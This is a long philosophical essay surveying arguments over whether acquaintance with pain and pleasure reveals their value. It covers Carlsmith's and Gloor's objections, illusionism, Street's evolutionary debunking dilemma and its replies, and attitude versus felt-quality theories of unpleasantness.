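In *Against Meta-Ethical Hedonism* (2022), Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument most of what Sinhababu and Rawlette say about experience, including that pleasure has a distinctive felt quality and that people are directly acquainted with it. He argues that acquaintance with a feeling still doesn't give anyone knowledge of its value, whether value is part of the natural world or something further. He counts felt qualities as natural even if physics can't capture them. He writes mainly about pleasure but applies the same points to pain.

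Suppose the badness of the cook's burn accompanies the feeling but is distinct from it. On the most standard versions of this view, such value has no effects on anything. Carlsmith points out that if non-natural goodness belonged to eating bricks instead of pleasure, or did not exist at all, people would have the same moral beliefs they have now. Acquaintance does not help, because the cook is acquainted with the feeling and not with any badness that accompanies it.

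Carlsmith illustrates the gap with an imaginary conversation between a hedonist and a nihilist, who thinks that nothing has value. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that he won't be wrong about how it feels. The hedonist concludes that the nihilist can't be wrong that pleasure is good. The nihilist replies that he said only that it *feels* good, which he meant as a description, and that he sees no reason to accept that anyone ought to promote it. He could also agree that the cook's burn feels bad without accepting that anyone ought to prevent it.

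The comparison with yellow fails for the same reason. Brightness is part of how yellow looks, so anyone acquainted with the look of yellow is acquainted with its brightness. But if badness is something beyond the feeling, it is not part of how a burn feels. Being acquainted with an experience also doesn't acquaint someone with all of its properties, as a hedonist might claim it does. The cook's burn happened at ten to seven, and she can't find that out by attending to how it feels.

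Hedonists could appeal instead to rational intuition, a supposed capacity to grasp truths about value somewhat as people grasp mathematical truths. But then pleasure and pain lose their special position. Carlsmith imagines a physicist, Phoebe, who strongly objects to experience machines, which give people pleasant lives in a simulation, and has hung a signed refusal on her front door. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her and puts her in a machine anyway. Wendell, who sees this happen, has a strong intuition that Allan has wronged her, even if she now feels better. If people can know by intuition that pleasure is good, Wendell can presumably know by intuition that Allan acted wrongly.

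Another possibility is that acquaintance itself extends to non-natural value. Carlsmith thinks non-naturalists should choose this version, but it is much more ambitious than the claim he granted. People plausibly know what their own experience is like, but it is far less plausible that they can also detect, by introspection, something that is not part of what it is like. The value would also have to influence what people say about it, which is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that physical events have only physical causes.

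If badness is instead a natural property, people can presumably detect it in ordinary ways, but someone has to establish which natural property it is. Rawlette does this by defining badness as a felt quality. If her definition is correct, the cook is acquainted with badness whenever she is acquainted with that quality, but this acquaintance doesn't show her that the definition is correct. In another of Carlsmith's dialogues, Wendell asks how he is to know that goodness is pleasantness by definition, and the hedonist offers to send him a chapter from Rawlette's book. If the chapter persuades him, he will have accepted the definition because of an argument about the concept of goodness, not through introspection.

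Sinhababu prefers to identify goodness with pleasure as chemists identify water with H2O, and he grants that a person could then recognise pleasure without being able to recognise goodness. In the 2023 essay, he considers the objection that introspection cannot detect value. He answers that value is identical to pleasure, and that people can tell by introspection whether an experience is pleasure.

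To support the identity, he offers a separate argument about moral feelings such as hope. He thinks these feelings represent the world, and are accurate when they resemble what they represent, as a good picture does. On this view, hope represents pleasure accurately because hope is itself pleasant, and this is true for every possible being that can feel hope. Even if this argument succeeds, people don't learn its conclusion just by feeling pain.

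Pearce's position is harder to place. Carlsmith takes him to be a naturalist on the whole, but quotes a remark that could fit either view: that, for reasons people do not understand, the pleasure-pain axis "discloses the world's inbuilt metric of value and disvalue". If badness is an aspect of the experience, Pearce needs to explain why that aspect counts as badness, and Carlsmith did not find an explanation in Pearce's work.

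A realist might reject the dilemma. Carlsmith separates descriptive facts from normative ones, but Rawlette's central idea is that a single felt quality can be both descriptive and normative. Some philosophers also think that acquaintance reveals the complete nature of a felt quality, so that there is nothing more to the look of red than what people find when they see red. On that view, if badness were part of the nature of unpleasantness, the cook could find it in the experience.

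This reply is coherent, but it assumes that badness is part of the nature of the feeling. The nihilist has been burned too, and he reports finding no badness in the feeling. The realist has to say that the nihilist missed it, which is awkward because the nature of the feeling is completely apparent to anyone who has it.

Carlsmith has some sympathy for connecting value with consciousness. If consciousness is not physical, it is hard to see how people's physical mouths come to say "I am conscious" *because* they are conscious. Non-natural value raises the same puzzle, and a solution to one might also solve the other. But that solution might also apply to mathematical knowledge and Wendell's judgment about Phoebe, in which case it would give pleasure and pain no special standing.

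### From "feels bad" to "is bad"

Bastian Stern reaches a similar verdict from a more sympathetic starting point. In his Oxford dissertation, *Pleasure, suffering and the experience of value* (2016), he argues that pleasant experiences are pleasant because people experience them as good. He therefore thinks value is part of what pleasure is like, which Carlsmith's nihilist need not accept. But he rejects what he calls the Hedonic-Evaluative Acquaintance Thesis, the view that people's intimate acquaintance with the value of their pleasures and pains makes their beliefs about that value especially secure against doubt.

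Stern examines two versions of the thesis. The first borrows from naive realism, the theory that people who see a tree are in direct contact with the tree, not just with an image of it. It holds that someone who feels pleasure is in direct contact with its goodness. The second version extends theories of how people know what their experiences are like to cover knowledge of value. Stern identifies the most appealing of these theories and argues that philosophers should not extend it this way.

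Stern's two conclusions are compatible because people can experience something as bad when it isn't, just as someone with a phobia can experience a harmless spider as dangerous. A defender of the disclosure claim will say that pain is different because the experience is about itself, so there is nothing outside it to get wrong. This plausibly rules out mistakes about how a pain feels, but it doesn't obviously rule out mistakes about whether the pain ought to be happening.

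Stern also explains why he cares mainly about the non-naturalist version. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he says that he wants to end suffering if it really has the kind of badness it seems to have. He is much less interested in promoting things merely because they fit a thinner definition of goodness, such as whatever mature common-sense morality considers good. This is a general problem for naturalists, who can make badness easy to detect by identifying it with something ordinary, but then have to explain why anyone should care about it under that description.

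Lukas Gloor, a moral antirealist, argues that "pleasure is good" combines two claims. The first is that, other things being equal, pleasure is unobjectionable and people often come to want it, which is uncontroversial but leaves a lot open. The second is that people ought to maximise pleasure, so that more is always better and anyone who doesn't value some pleasure is making a mistake. Gloor thinks introspection can't establish this more demanding claim, because that claim concerns how people should treat pleasure in every part of their lives, not just what pleasure feels like. He suspects that hedonists mistake their strong intuition about pleasure for part of the pleasure itself.

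Gloor offers himself as a counterexample. If his own life were the only one at stake, he would prefer a short and easy life to working hard for millions of happy years. He doesn't think pleasure feels different to him than to hedonists.

A defender of Rawlette appealed to her view that value just is the way pleasure feels. The defender proposed a test, much like her example of the scientist, in which people try to describe pleasure and pain in a language without words for good, bad or ought, and predicted that they would have to invent some. Gloor answered that "pleasure feels good" and "pleasure is good" still seem to be different claims, and that people can't establish the second just by observing how things are. The defender conceded that the argument was a bit circular, but thought this was hard to avoid when discussing felt qualities.

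The test is weaker than it sounds. "It made me scream, and I would have done anything to make it stop" conveys a good deal about a burn without using normative words. It doesn't fully convey the feeling, but no description fully conveys the look of red either, and we don't conclude from this that red is normative.

Gloor's counterexample doesn't carry over to suffering. Many people might decline to work for millions of years of bliss, but it is hard to imagine someone who knows what agony is like being indifferent to millions of years of it. This makes the step from "feels bad" to "is bad" more tempting than the step from "feels good" to "is good". An antirealist can still say that everyone's desperation to avoid agony is a fact about what people want.

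### Can people be wrong about their own suffering?

The objections from Carlsmith, Stern and Gloor would apply even if introspection were perfect, as would the worry that Kahane's neurologist learned only about a feeling and her reaction to it. Imagine a woman who could give an exact record of every moment of a migraine. Her record would leave out the badness if badness is something beyond the feeling. If badness is the feeling itself, she would still need a reason to think they are the same, and her accuracy about migraines does not provide one. People's actual introspection is imperfect, which raises further doubts about whether they always know that they are suffering.

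Carlsmith mentions several ways people seem to get their own experience wrong, though his argument does not depend on them. People's vision is poor away from the centre of their field of view, yet they tend to think they see clearly across most of it. Someone who glances at a speckled hen experiences many speckles but cannot tell how many. Another difficulty, which *Introspective Acquaintance* traces to the philosopher Franz Brentano, is that attending to an experience may change it. A man who concentrates on a mild ache to find out how unpleasant it is may make it more unpleasant.

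Timothy Williamson argues that people are not always in a position to know that they are in even a simple state, such as feeling cold. Suppose a man feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon, and warms up so slowly that he notices no difference from one moment to the next. At the last moment when he feels cold, he may correctly believe that he does, but a moment later he will be almost as confident of this and he will be wrong. Williamson concludes that the earlier belief was too close to error to be knowledge. A headache that fades over an afternoon would likewise have a last moment at which it was unpleasant. If Williamson is right, people are not always in a position to know even that they are suffering.

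These problems matter much less for agony, which is far from a borderline case. In *The Epistemology of Pain*, Dretske agrees with Thomas Reid and Saul Kripke that unfelt pains can't exist. Pearce made his claim about agony and despair, so he could give up the borderline cases without weakening it much.

### If felt qualities are an illusion

Illusionism challenges the appeal to introspection even in the clearest cases of suffering. Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish think that felt qualities only seem to exist. When a woman jams her finger in a door, her brain enters a state that makes her cry out and want relief. On the illusionist view, her introspection misrepresents this state as having an awful felt quality. Kammerer, in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, explains that illusionism appeals to physicalists because it removes the feature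 of the mind that is hardest to explain physically. If illusionism is true, badness can't be a felt quality, and nobody has ever discovered badness by being acquainted with such a quality.

Many people find illusionism incredible. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* applies the same reasoning to pain, on the grounds that people know they are in pain simply from experience, without inferring it from a philosophical theory. This is convincing up to a point, but an illusionist can agree that a woman whose finger hurts is in pain, if "pain" means the state that makes her cry out and want relief. The illusionist denies only that this state has the special felt quality that realists attribute to it. Whether it has that quality is a more theoretical question than whether her finger hurts.

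Kammerer raises a problem for illusionists themselves by asking what they should say about value. He describes a man called Piotr who wakes every night and spends an hour in the most excruciating pain imaginable. Piotr can't move or speak during that hour, and by morning he has forgotten it completely. The pain leaves no trauma and doesn't affect how he behaves. It still seems terrible, because of how it feels. But illusionists think that no pain has ever felt like anything in this sense, so they have to decide whether Piotr's pain is still bad and, if so, why.

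An illusionist who holds that things have value only because of felt experience would have to conclude that nothing in the actual world has value, which is nihilism. She could avoid this by allowing that other things matter too. Kammerer supports this option with a "zombie" Piotr, who is physically and functionally identical to the original but has no felt experience. For an hour each night, the zombie judges that everything is awful and intensely wants it to stop. Kammerer expects some people will feel a kind of empathy for him. If they are right to, unfelt desires and judgments can make a situation bad.

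That would save the illusionist from nihilism, but it might not preserve all of her ordinary moral beliefs. If she still thinks that felt pain *would* be bad, she should probably conclude that actual pain is less bad than people suppose, since it lacks the quality that would have made it worse. Torture and factory farming might then be less bad than people believe. She could avoid this conclusion only if something unfelt always made pain exactly as bad as the felt quality would have, which Kammerer thinks would be an amazing coincidence.

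Her remaining option is to deny that a felt quality, if it existed, would make pain bad. She can then say that actual pain is as bad as people think, if she can find something else that makes it bad. But she also has to explain why almost everyone believes that pain is bad because of how it feels.

Kammerer does not claim that his challenge refutes illusionism, and the challenge gives the disclosure claim little support. He observes that an illusionist can imagine Piotr's pain and agree that it would be bad, just as people who don't believe in dragons can agree that dragons would be frightening. If illusionism is true, her judgment can't come from acquaintance with felt badness, because no such thing has ever existed. A realist will reply that she can imagine such pain only because she has felt pain herself, whatever her theory implies. But the illusionist's confidence that the pain would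 be bad can't settle the matter, because it might have some other source.

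## Does evolution explain away the belief that pain is bad?

Almost everyone believes that pain is bad, and natural selection can explain this belief without assuming it is true. Animals that enjoyed burns and broken bones would have left few descendants. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) used explanations of this kind to make a general argument against realism about value.

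### Street's dilemma

Street starts from value judgments that are common across cultures, such as that survival is worth pursuing, that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that favours deserve a return. People could just as conceivably judge that a favour is a reason to harm whoever did it, but hardly anyone does. Street explains this by saying that ancestors who leaned toward the common judgments left more offspring. She thinks people inherit simpler inclinations, like a bird's pull toward feeding its chicks, rather than the judgments themselves, and that their reflective judgments grow out of these inclinations. If human beings had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and human ethics would presumably reflect this.

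A realist who accepts this has to say how selection is related to objective values. If there is no relation, Street argues, forming value judgments under selection's influence is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might get there, but only by luck. The realist may object that people can correct the course by reflecting on their values and revising them. Street answers that reflection only tests some value judgments against others, and that selection has influenced the whole set.

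Alternatively, selection may have favoured ancestors who could recognise objective values. Street calls this the "tracking account" and thinks it is a poor scientific hypothesis. An animal clearly benefits from noticing a fire or a predator, but it is much less clear what it gains from noticing that its offspring's survival is objectively valuable. Parents who cared for their young left more surviving offspring whether or not they were right to care. The simpler explanation is that such attitudes helped our ancestors reproduce. This also explains tendencies that many people reject on reflection, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. The tracking account can't explain those tendencies by saying that the judgments behind them are true.

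Street admits that her evolutionary claims are partly speculative, but her claim about pain requires little speculation. Selection would have led people to think that pain is bad whether or not it is objectively bad.

An evolutionary explanation of the belief that pain is bad does not show that the belief is false. A debunking argument discredits a belief by explaining where it came from. Kahane stresses in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that such an argument removes the belief's justification but leaves open whether it is true. Street still holds that pain is bad but gives up realism. If the badness of pain depends on people's attitudes, it is no surprise that the two match.

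Naturalists such as Rawlette and Pearce could argue that if badness is a feeling, people detect it whenever they are in pain, and it is easy to explain why natural selection gave them that ability. Street replies that the naturalist also needs to know that badness is this natural fact rather than another, and evolved attitudes may have shaped that opinion too.

### Did the hatred of pain come first?

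Another realist reply is that natural selection determined which things hurt, but not whether hurting is bad. Burns hurt because animals that felt pain near flames kept away from them. In a different environment, other things might have hurt instead, and the agony would have been just as bad. Assuming that these feelings are bad, this explains how bad feelings came to accompany injuries. But Street asks why anyone should trust that assumption.

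Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, extends the reply to the belief itself. He points out that an animal that already hates pain gains little by also believing that pain is bad. The belief might even be harmful if it led a parent to seek relief instead of protecting its young. So the belief is probably not itself an adaptation. Street could say that hating pain is the adaptation and the belief is a by-product of it.

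Bramble suggests instead that the earliest animals may have hated pain whenever they felt it, even though injuries did not yet hurt them. Random mutations could then have made injury painful for some of these animals, which would have done better because they avoided injury. If so, selection made use of a hatred that it had not produced, and a realist can explain that hatred as a response to pain's objective badness.

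Bramble also considers a rival account on which the feeling of pain and the hatred of it evolved together. On this account, hatred of a single feeling that many kinds of injury produce is easier to evolve than a separate aversion to each threat. Bramble objects that any feeling would then have worked, whereas pain seems to be *worth* hating. Bartle (2022), in *Defending Normative Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, similarly asks why animals in danger don't just see mauve or smell strawberries.

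Mauve probably would not have worked as a warning. Brand's leprosy patients ignored neutral warning signals, and an animal might ignore mauve. Pain is hard to ignore, which would explain why selection favoured it whether or not it is objectively bad. Bramble's own account also lacks evidence. He cites no animals that hated pain before injury hurt, and it is unclear what would have caused them pain. He concedes that something other than the usefulness of hating pain, or pain's badness, might explain why animals first hated it. Attitude theorists already have such an explanation. They think a feeling is unpleasant only if someone dislikes it, which would explain why animals have always disliked unpleasant feelings.

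Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism without relying on an account of early animals. If pain is bad, selection led people to a true belief without tracking the truth. If pain is not bad, realists who say it is are mistaken, but they would have been mistaken anyway. Skarsaune concludes that Street's dilemma poses no new problem for realists.

As Kahane points out, this doesn't support the belief that pain is bad unless realists are allowed to assume it from the start. That looks circular, but a ban on such assumptions may also rule out trusting perception, because nobody can show that perception is reliable without relying on some perceptual beliefs. Still, if realists can rely on their conviction about pain, other people can rely on their own convictions, including a father who is convinced that his children matter more than anyone else's.

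### Does acquaintance escape the argument?

Realists can also say that people believe pain is bad because they know what it is like, so the belief's evolutionary origin is irrelevant. According to Bartle, the utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer hint at this reply in a 2014 book but give very little detail.

Katz, in *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, thinks that pleasure and suffering plausibly track how well an animal's body is doing, and that young mammals depend on carers who can read their distress. These feelings therefore carry information, possibly about value as well. He adds that a brain state, a feeling and its disvalue may be one thing under three descriptions. If so, a world that contains disvalue is no more complicated than one that contains only the feeling, and Street can't claim that her explanation is simpler.

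That is a fair answer on simplicity, but it assumes the disputed claim that the feeling and the disvalue are identical. A pain can also represent a broken ankle accurately without representing value accurately. Katz acknowledges that he may only be exchanging one evolutionary just-so story for another.

Kahane still finds it plausible that pain is bad because of how it feels. But he distinguishes knowing what pain is like from having introspective access to its badness, so he is less of an ally here than his argument about the neurologist might suggest. A debunker can grant that people know exactly how a burn feels and still appeal to natural selection to explain why they judge it bad.

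Bartle argues that the judgment that pain is bad is unusually secure. He draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that most moral judgments come from quick emotional reactions. People disgusted by incest, for example, still condemn it when Haidt describes a case in which it harms nobody. Bartle thinks natural selection usually distorts moral beliefs through such emotions, which come between people and what they are judging. But when someone steps on a mousetrap, he argues, no emotion has time to influence their judgment that the pain is bad.

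Bartle argues that the experience of being averse to a sensation is bad, not the sensation alone. Aversion is therefore part of what people are judging, which is his reply to the objection that it distorts their judgment. He tests this with an example adapted from Street, about aliens who feel pain sensations but don't mind them. If scientists altered the aliens' nervous systems so that they felt the aversion a human feels during electrocution, Bartle thinks this would harm them, although they never evolved to care about such an experience.

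However, the relevant history is that of the humans consulting their intuitions about the aliens, not that of the aliens themselves. Selection has shaped humans to find such states terrible. Street's argument also doesn't depend on emotions. She worries that people would believe pain is bad whether or not that was true, which is possible even if they are directly aware of their pain.

The acquaintance reply therefore succeeds only if the disclosure claim is true. If a woman with a migraine perceives that her pain is bad, her belief isn't undermined by the fact that natural selection gave her this ability, just as her beliefs about what she sees aren't undermined by the fact that it gave her eyes. If she perceives only that the migraine feels dreadful, selection can explain why she also judges it bad. In either case, the debunking argument removes one popular support for realism, the fact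 that nearly everyone agrees pain is bad, because people would have agreed even if realism were false.

### Would debunking favour hedonism?

Some utilitarians have tried to use evolution to support their view. According to Kahane, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that natural selection explains, and so undermines, people's partiality toward themselves and their families. They think selection can't explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, because acting on that belief would have been a disadvantage, so they attribute it to reason. Katz similarly suggests that evolution may discredit the distinctions people draw between themselves and others, but not their perception that pain is bad.

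Kahane replies that the principle of impartiality doesn't determine what is good for anyone. Utilitarians have to add a theory of well-being, and the belief that pain is bad is about the easiest of all to debunk. The views that would survive are much stranger, such as the view that the good life consists in celibate communion with God, or in a Nietzschean pursuit of beauty that might even revel in pain. Delon notes in *Strangers to ourselves* that Nietzsche himself denied that suffering is intrinsically bad.

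Kahane also argues that evolution debunks both the belief that pain is bad and the belief that partiality is justified, or neither. A tendency to look after oneself is useless without some idea of what is good for oneself, so selection must have favoured both at once. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer say that the belief about pain survives rational reflection, partial parents can say the same about their partiality. This seems right, and it means that hedonists can't use evolution to debunk rival views while exempting their own.

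Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) offer a more practical reply in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*. They argue that debunking should lower people's confidence that pain is bad, but never to zero, and that the remaining confidence can still guide action. They imagine someone who can electrocute one person to stop a villain from electrocuting two others. She is 70 per cent confident in utilitarianism, which favours doing it, and 30 per cent confident in a theory that forbids it. They score each option under each theory and weight the scores by her confidence. If she is 99 per cent sure that pain is bad, electrocuting the one person scores 18.96 and refusing scores 11.04. If she is only 30 per cent sure, the scores are 16.2 and 13.8. Electrocuting the one person still scores higher, though by less, because if pain doesn't matter, each theory scores the two options equally.

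The order can change if electrocuting people without their consent is wrong on the rival theory even when pain is indifferent. With the scores Mogensen and MacAskill choose for that case, she should refuse once she is 90 per cent confident that pain is indifferent. So their result does not hold in every case, but it is useful to abolitionists, who could seriously doubt realism and still have good reason to work on ending suffering. It does not support realism, because it only concerns how people should act given whatever confidence in realism they have left.

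### Could a creature feel agony when it eats?

Evolution also raises a puzzle that seems more favourable to realists. Pleasure tends to accompany things that keep animals alive, such as eating, and pain tends to accompany things that damage them. William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that this would be very odd if feelings had no effects. He was attacking the view that consciousness is a by-product of the brain and never influences behaviour. If that view were true, burning might have felt delightful and breathing agonising without changing how animals behave. Selection could not have corrected the mismatch, because it can favour a feeling only if the feeling affects survival or reproduction. The fit is easier to understand if feelings do influence behaviour, since a creature that felt agony whenever it ate would stop eating.

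Rawlette, writing as Hewitt, makes a similar point by comparing feelings with colours. If the looks of red and yellow were swapped, people could still recognise bananas, which would look red. But she doubts that life would go on as before if good feelings accompanied everything the brain needs people to avoid and bad feelings accompanied everything it needs them to seek. She offers this as an intuition and says that she has no detailed hypothesis to support it. Pearce is more confident. In Pearce and Joy, he says that life on another planet couldn't evolve an inverted pain-pleasure axis. He allows that it might notionally have an inverted colour spectrum, though he is sceptical even of that.

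Whether Pearce is right depends on what else changes when the feelings are inverted. If agony still repels, a creature that feels it at every meal will starve. But if agony *attracted* this creature, it would suffer horribly at every meal and still be eager for the next one. It would eat as well as any other animal, so evolution would not select against it.

Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett build on this possibility in *Psychophysical Harmony: A New Argument for Theism*. They use "psychophysical harmony" to mean the fortunate fit between conscious experiences and the physical states and behaviour that go with them. Natural selection can explain why animals avoid fire. It can also explain why fire hurts, given laws that pair agony with avoidance. But it can't explain why those laws hold rather than laws that pair avoidance with bliss. Cutter and Crummett argue that the harmony is evidence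 for God because it is much less surprising if God exists.

Someone who wants to avoid that conclusion can argue that agony could never attract, because repelling whoever feels it is part of what agony is. Attitude theorists can easily make this argument, since they tie unpleasantness to dislike. Rawlette can make it only if the bad feeling and its power to repel are inseparable, which Corns disputes. Pearce also needs some connection of this kind, because natural selection alone doesn't rule out a creature that is attracted to its own agony.

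The fit between feeling and function is therefore good evidence that feelings have causal power, and some evidence that they have it by their nature. An antirealist can accept both conclusions. If agony by its nature repels every creature that feels it, that explains why they all avoid it, without any further fact that agony ought not to occur. A realist who identifies badness with the feeling can say that badness itself drives an animal away from a fire. But she needs a separate argument for that identification, because the feeling would explain the animal's behavior even if badness were something else.

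## Is pain bad because of how it feels or because we dislike it?

A woman's thighs ache whenever she goes downstairs the day after a long run in the hills. Hedonic value realists usually think the ache is unpleasant because of how it feels, and that its badness lies in that feeling. Attitude theorists think what matters is that she dislikes the ache or wants it to stop. The hope for convergence depends partly on who is right.

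Some attitude theorists want to explain what makes the runner's ache unpleasant, and others want to explain what makes it bad. These are different questions, since someone could think the ache is unpleasant because of how it feels but bad only if the runner minds it.

### The case for dislike

The main argument for attitude theories is that unpleasant experiences seem to have little in common. The runner's ache is dull and located in her legs, nausea is neither, and boredom and guilt have no obvious sensory quality. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* raises the same problem for pleasure by comparing a massage with scoring a goal, reading a well-crafted philosophy paper and being in love. It traces the point to Plato's *Philebus*, where Socrates remarks that a fool enjoys his foolish hopes while a sober man enjoys his sobriety.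 If unpleasant experiences share no common feeling, something else must make them unpleasant, and the obvious candidate is that people want them to stop.

In Chris Heathwood's precise version of this idea, a sensation is a pleasure if and only if the person who has it wants, at that moment and for its own sake, that very sensation to be occurring. A sensation is unpleasant if the person is averse to it in the same way. If the runner wants the ache gone only because she has a race on Saturday, her aversion doesn't count, because it concerns the ache's effects. Her satisfaction doesn't count either if she welcomes the ache only as a sign that she trained hard. The ache is unpleasant if, apart from these considerations, she wants to be rid of the feeling itself.

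Attitude theories also explain why an ache that nobody minds seems harmless. Suppose that by evening the runner's legs feel just the same, but she has stopped minding. The ache no longer seems bad, though it should still be bad if the badness belonged to the sensation alone. People with pain asymbolia, who report pain but do not seem to mind it, may be an extreme version of her case.

Wanting a sensation to stop does not always make it unpleasant. A monk may want, for its own sake, not to enjoy his lunch, and still find it delicious. Derek Parfit avoided this problem in a manuscript that Skarsaune quotes, where he separates "hedonic likings or dislikings" of present sensations from desires. Parfit hated the feel of velvet and the buzzing of houseflies, and he did not think anyone needs a reason for such dislikes. The monk wants not to enjoy the taste, but he does not dislike it in Parfit's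 sense. Someone can also want to avoid next week's toothache, but she can't dislike it in this sense until she has it.

Christine Korsgaard draws the more radical conclusion that pain is "our perception that we have a reason to change our condition", rather than a condition that gives us a reason to change it. Rawlette quotes this passage in the dissertation she wrote as Hewitt. To support her view, Korsgaard points out that lying down or taking a tranquilliser helps people in pain. She claims that these remedies don't change the sensations, and infers that the painfulness of the sensations must consist in the urge to fight them.

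The runner may well feel better on the sofa, but this is weak evidence for Korsgaard's view. Lying down takes the weight off sore muscles, so the sensations may change. Even if they don't, their unpleasantness may be a felt part of the experience, and it may ease as she relaxes. Korsgaard also has to explain what people perceive when a pain signals nothing wrong, as an ordinary headache may correspond to no injury or threat. If the headache itself is not the reason to take an aspirin, it is hard to see what the reason could be.

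### Street's dilemma about pain

Realists appeal to pain to try to answer Street's evolutionary argument, but she also has a separate argument about pain itself. She considers only whether a person's pain gives *that person* a reason to end it, because she thinks this is the easiest claim for realists to defend. She then asks whether disliking a sensation is part of what makes it a pain. By "disliking" she means something quite primitive that a grizzly bear could have, such as a felt push away from the sensation.

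Suppose the realist says that disliking is not part of pain. Then someone could be in pain and enjoy it. Street imagines a patient whose medicine stops a pain sensation from bothering him, and who then takes a miracle drug that makes him enjoy it. If the sensation comes from a broken leg, he still has good reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk. But the realist must also say that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it, and that he is mistaken if he thinks otherwise. On this view, a runner who came to love the ache in her thighs would still have something bad happening to her. Street finds this implausible, and adds that her evolutionary argument would apply to this claim as well.

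If the realist says instead that disliking is part of pain, the enjoyed sensation is not a pain and no longer poses a problem. But the badness of pain then depends on the sufferer's dislike, which Street counts as an evaluative attitude, so she concludes that pain is not bad independently of people's attitudes. The realist may object that a pain and the dislike of it feel like a single thing. Street replies that when Juliet sees Romeo dead, nobody could separate the sight from her reaction to it, yet the two are still distinct.

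Rawlette replies, as she did to Hall and Clark, that the negative reaction may itself be a bad feeling. She agrees with Street that the bare sensation is not bad. In the runner's case, the tightness in her thighs would be neutral, and the badness would be the nasty feeling that comes with it. That badness does not depend on any further reaction to the feeling.

This escapes the dilemma as Street states it, but we can still ask whether someone could enjoy the nasty feeling itself. If so, Rawlette must say that the feeling would still be bad, and she again faces the problem raised by the patient and his miracle drug. She suggests that people who seem to enjoy pain may be having a good feeling alongside the bad one, with neither changing the other's value. If nobody could enjoy the nasty feeling, the likely explanation is that disliking is built into it, and Street will say that its badness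 therefore depends on an attitude.

### Attitudes and judgments

Street's conclusion threatens realism only if depending on an attitude is the same as depending on a judgment, which it isn't. A toddler can dislike the pain of a scraped knee without judging anything, so pain's badness could depend on dislike without depending on any judgment.

Skarsaune makes this reply in detail. He accuses Street of conflating four states: feeling distress at a sensation, feeling an urge to escape it, believing that there is a reason to stop it, and believing that it is bad. The beliefs can't be necessary for pain, because animals without concepts can feel it. The distress or the urge may well be necessary, but realists never claimed that value is independent of those. Thomas Nagel, for instance, thinks that pain involves involuntary aversion but still treats its badness as a model case of objective value.

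The reply works, but it makes objectivity rather easy to achieve. Perhaps disliking a sensation makes it bad only because disliking *anything* makes it bad. Then a man's dislike of his neighbour's cheerfulness makes that cheerfulness bad in the same way. It would be a judgment-independent fact that he dislikes it, but suffering would have no special standing. A mind with different dislikes would have different values without missing any fact about what is bad.

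In *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, Kahane shows how a realist can resist this. He grants that pain is bad only when people dislike it, and that they might not have disliked it. A subjectivist, in his sense, says the sensation is bad because the person wants it to stop. An objectivist can say instead that the bad thing is the whole state of having the sensation and disliking it. Both agree that the runner has a reason to take an aspirin now, but they disagree about pain at other times. Parfit imagined a man who minds pain like anyone else while it lasts, but doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The objectivist says he has a strong reason not to, because he will be suffering on Tuesday. The subjectivist has to find that reason in the man's own desires, which may not include a suitable one.

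Kahane admits that the objectivist's position looks mysterious so far, because it is unclear why a neutral sensation and a neutral desire should be bad in combination. He answers that the dislike is itself felt. Emotions and conscious desires are experiences, although they are not sensations. Suffering can therefore be bad because of what it is like to have a sensation and dislike it. He calls this the Experiential Dislike Theory.

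Kahane defends the theory by asking whether someone could have an experience that feels exactly like excruciating pain and be enjoying it. He can't make sense of this. Yet if dislike were an unfelt desire, it could presumably come and go while the whole experience stayed the same. Parfit suggested to him that a strong dislike might change how a sensation feels, even though this change isn't what makes the sensation bad. Kahane replies that if dislike merely causes the change, it might have failed to cause it, so the experience could still feel the same with or without the dislike.

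He also argues that unfelt dislike would let people suffer without knowing it, because people can be wrong about what they want. Here he relies on the awareness reading of "self-intimating", on which nobody can suffer without knowing it. A possible counterexample is a man who realises only on holiday how miserable his job has been making him, though perhaps he felt the misery all along and never attended to it.

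Kahane's argument works against theories on which the dislike need not be conscious. But an attitude theorist can agree that only conscious dislikes count. She and Kahane will then agree about which states are bad but disagree about why. He thinks suffering is bad because of how it feels, whereas she thinks it is bad because the sufferer consciously dislikes it. Thought experiments can't easily settle this, because on both views the feeling and the dislike always occur together.

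### Is there a feeling of unpleasantness?

If felt dislike makes experiences unpleasant, it has to be present in nausea, grief and sore thighs alike, so the heterogeneity problem comes back. Kahane answers it by comparing unpleasantness with colour. Scarlet and turquoise look very different, and nobody can find an extra ingredient that they share, but both are colours. Unpleasantness might be a general type, like colour, rather than a specific quality, like redness.

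The comparison with colour shows that experiences can belong to one felt type without sharing an obvious ingredient, but it gives less support to the claim that unpleasant experiences belong to one type. Colours form an order in which red shades into orange and orange into yellow, but nausea does not shade into grief in any comparable way. People can rank nausea and grief by how bad they are, though an attitude theorist will say the ranking only reflects how much people want each to stop.

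Other philosophers defend the felt quality more directly. Stuart Rachels compared four accounts of what makes a backache or nervousness unpleasant: that it represents bodily damage, that it inclines people to fight it, that they dislike it, or that it has certain intrinsic features. He defended the last, but conceded that his objections to the dislike account were weaker than those to the other two. Ivar Labukt argued that philosophers had dismissed "hedonic tone", a felt quality common to pleasures, too quickly, because neither introspection nor science clearly shows that pleasures lack one. That seems right, since someone eating a stew may be unable to pick out the salt even though she would notice at once if it were missing.

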